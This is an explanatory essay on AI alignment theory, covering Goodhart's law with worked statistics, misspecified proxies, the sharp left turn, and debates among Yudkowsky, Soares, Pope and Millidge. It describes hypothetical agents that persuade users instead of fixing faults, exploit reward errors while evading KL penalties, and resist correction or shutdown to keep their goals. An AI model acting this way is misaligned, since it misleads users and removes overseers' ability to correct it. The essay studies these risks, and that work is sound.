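The persuasive support agent is a causal case because it changes the user's opinion directly without fixing the fault. From its developers' point of view, it is also an adversarial case.

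According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to deal with because statistics can correct for the known sort of noise it involves. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply when a system is scaled up, often with little or no warning.

### Picking the best of many options

The support example contains one new option, chosen to cause trouble. To see what happens with many ordinary ones, give each option a true value $V$, which is how good it is for people, and an error $E$, which is how much the agent overrates it. The agent picks the option with the highest score $S = V + E$. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since $V$ and $E$ vary equally, half of any score is true value on average:

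$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected true value of the agent's pick is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{pick}}] = \frac{1}{2}\,\sqrt{2}\; m_n = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$m_n$ is about 1.54 for 10 options and 3.24 for 1,000. The expected true value of the pick is therefore about 1.09 for 10 options and 2.29 for 1,000, half its apparent value in both cases. An agent without errors would do better on average, by 0.45 with 10 options and by 0.95 with 1,000. But people are still much better off when the flawed agent has 1,000 options than when it has 10.

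This is regressional Goodhart. The statistical correction is to halve every score, which makes the agent's expectations accurate but doesn't change how it ranks the options, so it makes the same choice.

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. In a standard normal distribution, one draw in a thousand exceeds 3.1 and one in a million exceeds 4.8. If instead the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, for $x$ of at least 1, then one error in a thousand exceeds 32 and one in a million exceeds 1,000. Among a million options, the largest error is far larger than any difference in true value, so the agent's pick depends almost entirely on error. If the errors are independent of true value, the pick is little better than random. The first few options help somewhat, but as the number grows, the expected true value of the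 pick falls back towards the average of all options.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It considers the options that score above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit, which resembles picking the best of more and more options. It assumes that the true value $V$ and the error $E$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite average, that $E$ is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and that the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter than that of $E$. The average true value of the options above the threshold then approaches the average over all options. If the tail of $E$ instead thins out faster than any exponential, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold grows without limit.

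### When errors and true values are linked

The good result for light tails also requires the agent's errors to be independent of the options' true values, as Kwa and colleagues show. In their counterexample, the agent rates very good and very bad options exactly, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 about options whose true value is between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet almost all the highest scores go to middling options that the agent overrates, so raising the threshold eventually stops helping.

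Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such links more systematically. If $V$ and $E$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, they show that the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the fraction is one half, as before. They assume that true values vary more than errors ($a > b$), which guarantees that the fraction is positive and that more selection helps. Without this assumption, the fraction can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is −1/4, and the expected true value of the pick falls from −0.54 for 10 options to −1.15 for 1,000. But higher scores would then tend to go with lower true values among ordinary options too, so training would probably expose the problem.

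In their other case, which is worse, the errors have a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to occur on the options with the least true value. As the threshold $m$ rises, the average true value above it shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where $b$ now measures how fast the tail of the errors thins out. If $b$ is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter. The average falls faster when the tail is lighter and $b$ is larger, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the weight of the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

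Kwa and colleagues provide a little evidence about which case applies to language models. They studied two open reward models, networks that predict how people would rate an answer and that developers often use to train language models. They examined the scores these models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. One test was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that optimising hard against reward models made true performance worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on true value. Both reward models were small, and a reward model's errors are not the same as the errors in a trained agent's own preferences.

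More options help when the top-ranked options rank high mostly because they are good, even if the agent's ranking is noisy. If they rank high mostly because the agent overrates them, adding options is useless, and it is harmful if the agent overrates bad options most. All these models assume that new options come from the same distribution as the old ones. The support agent's fourth option did not, and nobody could have learned this from statistics about the first three.

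### Preferences that leave something out

Scarcity is a reason to expect the most overrated options to be bad. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with $L$ attributes that people care about, such as the quality of a service or the well-being of its users. People always prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. Taking resources from the others doesn't lower the proxy, and the robot can use those resources to increase the attributes that raise it.

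Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the robot raises these two equally, the totals change as follows:

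| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot makes people better off at first, because the attributes in its proxy were the scarce ones. An observer who stopped watching halfway would conclude that the proxy works well. A robot with more options can move further along the same path, and people end up worse off than they were at the start.

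Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot settles in a final state, every attribute its proxy omits is at its minimum. This may not be a disaster, since 14.14 is not far below 16. Their main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when the benefit of each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

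Three other assumptions matter when applying this to trained agents. The proxy gives an omitted attribute no weight, whereas a trained agent might give it some. The robot optimizes its proxy as far as possible. The limit on resources is fixed, but a capable agent might invent things that relax it and leave more of everything.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply results like these to general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal as a formula, so nobody can measure the tail of the gap between it and the training objective. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting model size.

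They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Not knowing the tail doesn't by itself make the bad case likely, so they add that the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. But having many dimensions can make the tail of the total error either lighter or heavier. A sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has a light tail, while one heavy-tailed error among them makes the tail of the sum heavy. Their argument also concerns how training selects a model. It applies to an agent's choice among actions only if the agent's own ranking contains errors of the same kind.

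### Capability growth as a distribution shift

In item 12 of MIRI's "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky counts a rise in intelligence as a distribution shift. The previous section's notation, where $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to an agent in situation $x$, shows why. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes $x$, whereas becoming more capable enlarges $A(x)$ while $x$ stays the same. A support agent that gets the same requests from the same users can therefore face a choice it never faced in training. Testing a less capable version of the agent does not remove this shift, even if the test inputs match real use perfectly.

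Behaviour can change suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. The approval-seeking agent fixes every fault it can until persuasion earns more than 2 in approval, and then it fixes none. Its preference would show earlier on faults it cannot fix, because even weak persuasion earns more approval there than admitting failure. Testers who already suspect that the agent seeks approval can use such faults to check.

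According to item 12, a problem may also return after a first patch has suppressed it. Suppose the developers penalise false statements heavily enough that persuasion no longer benefits the agent. The agent goes back to fixing faults until it is skilled enough to mislead users with only true statements. The same preference then leads to the same result by a different method.

Developers could in principle add the new options to training, as they added moved coins to CoinRun. Yudkowsky expects this to fail where it matters most, for reasons he gives in items 10 and 14 of the list. Nobody can train an agent by letting it take lethal actions and then scoring the results, and a real opportunity to overpower its developers may not appear until the agent is already dangerous. So good behaviour would have to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones. How serious this problem is depends on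 whether dangerous options are similar enough to safe ones, such as cheating on a small task, for training on the safe ones to help.

An Alignment Forum page uses the term *context disaster* for cases where an AI's good behaviour before it is very smart fails to predict good outcomes afterwards. The page compares the two stages to two barrels. Draws from one barrel can be evidence about the other if the barrels are similar, even if their contents differ. Good behaviour by a weaker agent is therefore some evidence about a stronger one, but people disagree about how much. According to the page, people who expect alignment to be difficult think the surprise at such a failure should be about 1 on a scale of 10.

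The new ways of thinking that come with higher intelligence could also change the preferences themselves, which would add to the effects described here.

### Agents that do not search the extremes

All these arguments apply to an agent that looks hard for the option it ranks highest. An agent might instead satisfice, meaning it accepts any option that is good enough. In the example with normal errors, suppose an agent picks at random among the options that score above 2. Their average true value is about 1.32, whether the agent has found 10 options or 1,000. Adding options doesn't change the average, even with heavy-tailed errors, as long as the new options resemble the old ones and the threshold stays the same. But a satisficing agent gives up the benefit of further search, since a maximising agent with normal errors and 1,000 options would average 2.29.

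Satisficing offers less protection when the new options are of a different kind. For a support agent that accepts any approval of at least 2, fixing and persuading are both good enough. If it knows one way to fix the fault and 99 ways to persuade the user, and it picks at random, it will nearly always persuade. If it tries familiar methods first and stops as soon as one works, it will fix the fault, but its safety then comes from the order of its search.

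A more direct approach is to keep the agent's behaviour close to something familiar. Developers of language models commonly do this during reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new behaviour $P$ and the old behaviour $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

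Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting divergence from the old behaviour can fail badly when rewards are heavy-tailed. There is then some behaviour that earns an arbitrarily high reward, diverges arbitrarily little from the old behaviour, and has almost no more true value.

The method is to take extreme actions very rarely. For the earlier errors, the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$, so under the old behaviour one action in a million has an error above 1,000. An agent that takes such actions 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average score by about 20, with a divergence of only 0.08. If it instead takes actions with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 actions, the gain is the same but the divergence is about 0.00015, so on average its behaviour has hardly changed.

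This proves that such behaviour exists but not that training would find it, and Kwa and colleagues think it often would not. Light-tailed rewards prevent this behaviour because a small divergence then allows only a small gain in reward. An upper limit on the reward also prevents it, as does a stricter definition of closeness. For example, if no action may become more than ten times as likely as it was, the expected harm can be at most ten times that of the familiar behaviour.

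Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other limits. In the first, the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for people. But the robot then has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the second, a person keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. In the recommendation example, the person would redirect the robot at the halfway point. Updating the proxy guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and does not interfere with the updates.

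In item 5 of his list, Yudkowsky responds to proposals for limited agents by arguing that weak systems are safe but useless. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not stop a less careful developer from building something dangerous soon afterwards. This objection concerns competition, not the agent's preferences. It is strongest for tasks that require an agent to go far beyond familiar behaviour. For tasks like customer support, where a known solution usually exists, limiting the agent reduces its usefulness much less.

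## Why might abilities carry over to new situations when preferences do not?

An agent with a bad preference can do little harm in an unfamiliar situation if it also loses its skill there. Yudkowsky argues in items 21 and 22 of MIRI's "AGI Ruin" that it will keep its skill. He writes that capabilities "generalize further than alignment" once they start to generalise far. Alignment here means how well an agent's preferences match what its developers intended. One reason he gives is that experience of the world corrects an agent's mistaken beliefs but not its unwanted preferences. The other is that good thinking has a simple core that good values lack.

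### What the world corrects

Suppose an agent learned in the red-door mazes to push doors open and to go for red things, and can still learn after training. In a new building with sliding doors, the agent pushes a door and nothing happens, so it tries other movements until the door opens. Later it comes to a blue door and a red key, and it takes the key. It expected to get the key and it did, so nothing prompts it to stop going for red things.

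An agent that plans like this picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, r(s')$$

Here $p$ is the agent's estimate of how likely outcome $s'$ is if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r$ is how much it values that outcome. After acting, the agent sees what happened and can compute its prediction error, $-\log p(s' \mid s, a)$, itself. It can't compute an error for $r$ from anything it observes. Developers can correct $r$ during training, but only where a wrong $r$ leads to behaviour that scores worse.

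The argument applies to what an agent values for its own sake. A mistake about means is a false belief, which experience corrects. If the agent goes for red things only because it believes they are doors, it will learn otherwise when it reaches the red key and finds that it isn't a door.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better beliefs can even make a bad preference more harmful. For the support agent that values approval, fixing a fault is worth 2, successful persuasion is worth 3, and failed persuasion is worth nothing. If the agent thinks persuasion works half the time, it expects an attempt to be worth 1.5, so it fixes the fault. If it then learns that persuasion really works nine times in ten, the expected value rises to 2.7 and it stops fixing faults, which leaves the user worse off than when the agent's belief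 was false.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, describes how a capable agent might repair its own flaws. Suppose a model learns a false rule from its training data, that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it later uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the mistake and drop the rule. Suppose training also gave the model a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but whether it tries to remove the desire depends on what else it wants.

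An AI agent might want to have the values its trainers intended. The essay responds that somebody must first instil that desire, cleanly enough for it to dominate the agent's other desires. This is necessary, but less demanding than instilling every value correctly, because an agent with that desire would have a reason to find and report its other flaws.

The author also argues that mistakes in training do less harm to abilities than to preferences. If engineers mean to train a model on weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model still learns something useful. General problem-solving lowers almost any loss, whereas good values lower the loss only if someone has designed it with care, and otherwise may even raise it. For example, a model with human-like empathy that is trained on ten million calculus problems might spend part of its effort considering whether they are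 the best use of its time, and so do worse than a model that just solves them.

That last example is speculation. Such wondering might barely hurt performance, or training could remove it and leave the empathy. But the CoinRun experiments showed that a small, steady push over millions of steps can determine which of two preferences an agent ends up with, so even a slight disadvantage is not obviously harmless.

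### A simple core and a free parameter

Yudkowsky's second reason, in item 22, is that general intelligence works because of a relatively simple structure rather than a separate trick for each problem. He sees no such structure for good values. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), compares the structure to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for everything else. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different training tasks, so improving at any of them tends to move it towards the same way of thinking, which he calls an attractor well. What the system is optimising for is a free parameter of the well, and nothing comparable pulls that parameter towards what the developers want.

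On this view, the core also works against safety measures such as making an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky argues in item 23 that corrigibility conflicts with reasoning about goals, because an agent sent for coffee cannot bring it if someone switches the agent off. In item 24 he compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system that already knows arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on problems like those in training, but he expects it to fail on very different ones. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down without also trying to cause the shutdown.

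Nobody has written the core down, and the main evidence that it exists is that humans can do many things evolution never trained them to do, such as landing on the Moon. A commenter on Soares's essay grants that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals each have a structure, but asks why an AI should not acquire the first structure well before the second. The commenter points out that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet the industrial revolution gave people enormous amounts of energy and no ability to create matter. If AI systems can in practice learn the first structure without the second, they could do excellent science for years before they consistently resist shutdown.

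The other half of the premise, that good values have no simple core, matters less than it seems. A model can learn something complicated if it has enough data, as language models learned English spelling. The question is whether the data and the training method make the agent act on human values, and simplicity is only one thing that could help.

### The sharp left turn

Soares's essay is the best-known account of how the asymmetry might play out. He predicts that some AI will at some point become so good at general thinking that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained specifically for its most skilled feats. He also predicts that its alignment will not carry over as its abilities do, and he calls this the sharp left turn. The AI would not need to rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans overtook other animals without being able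 to redesign their own brains.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue goals described in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as other questions. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system makes the "sharp left turn", in which its abilities begin to carry over to many new situations. Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, because being shut down gets in the way of nearly any goal.

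In item 15 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky adds that a fast gain in ability may break many safeguards at about the same time. This matters because developers can study and repair failures that happen one at a time.

Both men use human evolution as their example of such a turn. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the jump in human abilities had causes peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only slight changes in their genes carry over. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, progress became far faster. Gradient descent already keeps what a model learns from one step to the next, so AI training has no comparable loss of learning to eliminate.

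Pope sees two ways abilities could still grow quickly. AIs could help with AI research, or they could look for new training data themselves. An AI might, for example, collect and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do. He thinks the risks are manageable, since training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act in similar ways in similar circumstances. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* describes both routes as highly analogous to human culture, in which people work out how to train other people, and which Pope holds responsible for the jump in human abilities. Its author nevertheless expects a less abrupt takeoff than the original story suggests.

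Pope's objection is about speed. If he is right, developers will probably see preferences go wrong in weaker systems and have time to respond, but feedback from the world still won't correct those preferences. An asymmetry between abilities and preferences could exist without a sharp turn, and would then be much less dangerous.

He has separate reasons to be optimistic about values. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that AI systems learn by processes quite similar to people's and from data that people wrote. He also expects several broad goals to be easier to instil than one narrow one, because human values form that way. He later told Liron Shapira, in *AI Alignment Is Solved*, that he thinks alignment "has been basically solved". Similar learning processes could make human-like values more likely, but they do not give the agent any outside check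 on the values it learns.

### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion. He argues that judging which outcomes are good, which an agent must do to behave well, is usually easier than bringing outcomes about, which it must do to be capable. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, long before they can arrange to get it. He writes that most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or failing to achieve it, and few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

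He finds the same pattern in machine learning. A reward model is often a small network or a single layer added to a large model, which handles the harder task of understanding. The fact that such a small addition works suggests that the large model already represents what people value, having learned it from text in which people often discuss their values.

Millidge also argues that uncertainty is easier to handle in judging than in acting, because a cautious judge can assume that anything unfamiliar is bad. Suppose an agent scores each option by estimating its value and subtracting twice the uncertainty of that estimate. If it values fixing the fault at 2 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and persuasion at 3 with an uncertainty of 1, the scores are 1.8 and 1, so it fixes the fault. But if its uncertainty about persuasion is only 0.2, persuasion scores 2.6 and the agent chooses it instead. Caution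 therefore protects people from an option that the agent overrates only if the agent is uncertain enough about that option.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of Millidge's evidence, because an agent can judge correctly what people value without ranking its own options by that judgement, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Soares anticipated such evidence in 2022, when he said that he expected language models to do as well on moral questions as on others, and that this would not be reassuring. Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in systems that act partly from trained habit rather than only by planning for a stated goal.

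He also grants that an agent optimising directly against a reward model may exploit the model's errors, especially if the agent is much more powerful than the model. The comparison with proofs fails here too, because a proof checker applies fixed rules to every line, while a judge of plans must know what a plan would do. According to items 29 and 30 of MIRI's list, people will lack this knowledge about the most useful plans of an AI that understands things they don't. It may be easy to judge a fully described outcome even when nobody can describe it fully.

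Carlsmith argues that language models acquire concepts such as honesty before their reward training begins. Developers would then only need to connect a model's choices to a concept it already has.

### Learning without supervision

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, reviewed the dispute in January 2025 and argued that the two sides have different systems in mind. He describes progress in any field as a loop in which someone produces ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them. People and institutions run this loop today. A language model that learned mostly from their results has human concepts and human judgements about the things it can do, and Millidge's argument fits it fairly well. An AI that ran the loop by itself would eventually discover things that no human text describes. It would keep learning what works from its successes and failures, but its preferences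 would come from training that took place before those discoveries.

AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself, according to item 1 of MIRI's list. The rules of Go determine who has won, so it could learn to play better from every game without a human teacher, but no number of games could have taught it whether winning was worth wanting.

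Byrnes grants that a sharp left turn would not happen if AIs always shared their supervisors' concepts, powers and ways of thinking, and if the supervisors kept realigning them at every step, but he doubts that this will be the case. So the disagreement depends partly on how companies will build AI. A commenter on Pope's essay argues that learning without supervision matters only if data run short, because developers will use human-supervised learning if it remains plentiful and more efficient. But human data run out where an AI knows more than any person, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger.

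### How preferences themselves might change

So far the agent has kept its preferences and met new situations. Its preferences could also change, for instance because they conflict. Suppose an assistant chooses honesty over pleasing the user, pleasing the user over finishing quickly, and finishing quickly over honesty. These choices go in a circle, which does no harm as long as the assistant never faces all three at once. If it later notices the circle and wants to be consistent, it has to give up one of the choices, and the result depends on which:

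| Choice given up | Settled ranking |
|---|---|
| Speed over honesty | Honesty, pleasing, speed |
| Honesty over pleasing | Pleasing, speed, honesty |
| Pleasing over speed | Speed, honesty, pleasing |

All three rankings are consistent, and each keeps two of the three old choices, so the assistant can't use consistency to decide which to adopt. This is a small example of the "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints" in item 21, which are different sets of preferences that an agent would keep after thinking them over. Reflection can still end well, because the assistant will probably adopt the first ranking if honesty is much the strongest of its three drives or if it asks its developers.

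Continued learning can change an agent's preferences without any reflection by the agent. If its weights still change after release, it learns from whatever reward it receives, even if nobody chose that reward carefully. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents changed in a second stage of training, and a working agent rewarded for closing support requests is in effect going through another such stage. Self-modification differs because the agent makes the change on purpose, by editing itself or designing a successor, so it can first consider whether the change serves its current preferences.

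A preference can also lose its reference. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If its goal refers to those states and it then replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer say anything definite. De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state of the new model into a mixture of old states, choosing the translation that makes the two models behave as alike as possible. The value of a new state is then

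$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

where $\varphi(s \mid s')$ is the share of old state $s$ in the translation of new state $s'$.

In a simplified example, a delivery agent's old model has only two states, "delivered", worth 1, and "not delivered", worth 0. Its new model adds "left in a locker". Customers complain about 10 per cent of delivered parcels, 90 per cent of undelivered ones and 40 per cent of those in lockers. A mixture of 62.5 per cent "delivered" and 37.5 per cent "not delivered" gives the same complaint rate as the locker, so a parcel in a locker is worth 0.625. But suppose the agent instead matches the states by whether customers have their parcels by evening, and they have all of the delivered parcels, none of the undelivered ones and 20 per cent of those in lockers. The locker is then worth 0.2. The translation depends on which outcome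 the agent treats as important, and its old goal did not specify this.

The delivery company could simply tell the agent what lockers are worth. The problem is harder if people also lack the new concepts, or if the goal involves something like consent, whose boundaries people dispute. An agent that learned human concepts from text and refines them gradually will probably run into many small problems of this kind but few crises.

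### When an agent would keep its goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a goal-directed system has reason to protect its goals from change. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve, so the agent will try to prevent the alteration. In general, an agent that now has preference $U$ judges a switch to another preference $U'$ by $U$ itself, and normally

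$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{future self pursues } U'] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{future self pursues } U]$$

A future self that aims at something else will rarely do better by the present standard than one that aims at that standard.

Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent may have a preference about its own preferences that it can satisfy only by changing them. Storing a preference may use more resources than the preference is worth. An agent may also benefit from changing a preference and letting others see the change, for example to make a threat credible.

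The inequality applies only if the agent has a single consistent $U$, which the assistant with circular choices doesn't have. The agent must also foresee the change and be able to prevent it. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may not notice its goal drifting, and one in training can't stop gradient descent from altering its weights unless it understands its situation well enough to influence the process. Finally, $U$ must still be meaningful in the agent's latest model of the world. If the concepts have changed, the agent can't protect the old goal until it has decided what that goal refers to.

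So Omohundro's argument fits self-modification by a coherent, far-sighted agent, while the arguments for change fit an agent that is still a bundle of drives. An agent might develop from the second kind into the first as it becomes more capable. Its preferences would then be easier to change before this happens than after, so the earlier period would be the better time for developers to intervene. Goal preservation would protect good preferences as well as bad ones, and an agent with bad preferences would resist correction unless it valued correction in its own right.

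### Observations that would favour each side

A fair test of the asymmetry has to measure both how well an agent still achieves its own goals and how often its choices still match the intended ones after the same change in situation. Yudkowsky expects the agent to stay competent while its choices match the intended ones less often. Millidge's argument implies that, as tasks get harder, an agent will still recognise and reject bad outcomes even where it can no longer produce good ones.

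Two recent results count somewhat against the idea that good behaviour spreads easily to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, in a stage between pre-training and the later training for use. This affected the model's behaviour in tests close to the training documents, but the effect faded in tests further away. On realistic chat and agent tasks, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about misbehaving AI. *Selective Generalization* reports a consistent trade-off in which training that improves a model's abilities tends to make its alignment worse, and merely mixing in alignment data is not enough to prevent this. However, OpenAI calls its findings early, and they concern one kind of training whose effects failed to carry over, which is different from an agent losing a well-established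 preference as it becomes more capable.

Byrnes's account suggests a different experiment. Researchers could let one copy of an agent learn for a long time in a field with its own tests of success, such as mathematics or engineering, with no human feedback on its values. They could then compare its choices with those of a copy that stopped learning. Continued learning would look much less dangerous if the two still agreed after the first had gone well beyond human knowledge. But if their choices diverged even within familiar fields, the danger could arise before the agent reached superhuman ability.

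Researchers could test reflection in a similar way by starting many copies of an agent with slightly different drives, having each resolve the conflicts among its drives, and comparing the values they settle on. If copies from many starting points settled on the intended values, good values would have something like the attractor well that Soares says they lack. Scattered results would support Yudkowsky's claim that reflection has many possible endpoints.

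Soares admits that his view is hard to test. He expects systems to look increasingly aligned on our measures before the sharp left turn, so good results barely change his mind, and he concedes that sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He hasn't specified those thresholds, but he hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

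## What does human evolution show about trained preferences?

Nobody has yet trained an AI far more capable than people and seen what it prefers, so Yudkowsky and Soares rely on human evolution. It is the only known case in which an outer search produced a general intelligence, and humans mostly want things other than passing on their genes. Critics disagree about which part of this history resembles AI training, and some deny that humans count as a failure.

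### From fitness to sweeteners

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success at passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. A woman shares on average half as many genes with a niece as with her own child, so helping her sister raise two extra children adds as much to her fitness as having one more child herself.

Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a creature that wants only to pass on its genes. It would need no separate drive to eat, because it would know that an animal that starves leaves no offspring, and it "wouldn't invent condoms or cookies".

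People did invent them, and the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses taste to explain why. As with the squirrel's hoarding, the simple mechanism was easier to evolve. Genes that connected a sugar sensor on the tongue to the brain's existing reward system helped immediately. A preference for nutrition itself would have required a concept of health and knowledge of which foods are healthy. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for having children.

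Later, people learned to make food much sweeter than fruit, and someone who eats only the tastiest food now will find it harder to attract a mate and have children. Artificial sweeteners keep the taste and remove the calories, and contraception similarly separates sex from having children. People's options grew to include ways of satisfying the old proxies that did nothing for fitness, and this required no change in what they enjoy.

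In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The offer includes adjusting your attractiveness to mates so that the change doesn't reduce it. A fitness maximiser would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects you would too. He grants that no small change to human psychology is likely to raise fitness much, since evolution would probably have found it already, but hardly anyone would judge the offer by how many descendants it would give them.

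The claim that animals are not fitness maximisers is not very controversial, but people disagree about what it implies for AI. According to a commenter on Soares's essay, evolutionary psychologists stopped describing animals as fitness maximisers in the late 1980s. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead described them as having a set of specialised adaptations that respond to things such as food, mates and kin.

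### What corresponds to training?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to gradient descent and fitness to the outer loss. Byrnes, like Turner, prefers to compare AI training to the learning a person does during life. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he gives evolution the role of designing that learning process. The two comparisons are roughly these:

| Human history | If evolution is the training | If a lifetime is the training |
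|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers' search for a few good settings |
| Genome | The network's weights | The code that trains and runs the agent |
| Innate rewards, such as sweetness | The agent's drives | The reward function |
| Learning during life | Learning after training | Training |
| An adult | The trained agent | The trained agent |

Pope uses the right-hand comparison to reject the evidence from fitness altogether. A modern person's brain learned its values from modern experience, not from life on the ancient savannah, so ancestral and modern humans are different training runs of a similar system. The difference in their behaviour is therefore not an example of one trained system going wrong in new conditions.

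Pope adds that natural selection makes no correction when someone learns a habit that lowers their fitness. At a conservative estimate of two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while natural selection takes one step per generation. To repeat the failure, developers would have to build a learner whose own reward did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than they used to design it, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this.

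*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. It argues that few arguments from past cases would survive if we had to discard a case once we understood its mechanism and found that it did not apply directly. This is a fair objection to ignoring evolution entirely, but knowing the mechanism does help to decide which lessons carry over, and Pope is right that evolution's mechanism differs from that of ordinary AI training.

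Pope's point about separate training runs is weaker for contraception. When the pill went on sale around 1960, many adults who had grown up without it started taking it. They did not need a new upbringing to make this choice. On his account, though, these adults had been trained by their brains' reward signals rather than by fitness, so the better question is whether people's values depart from those signals.

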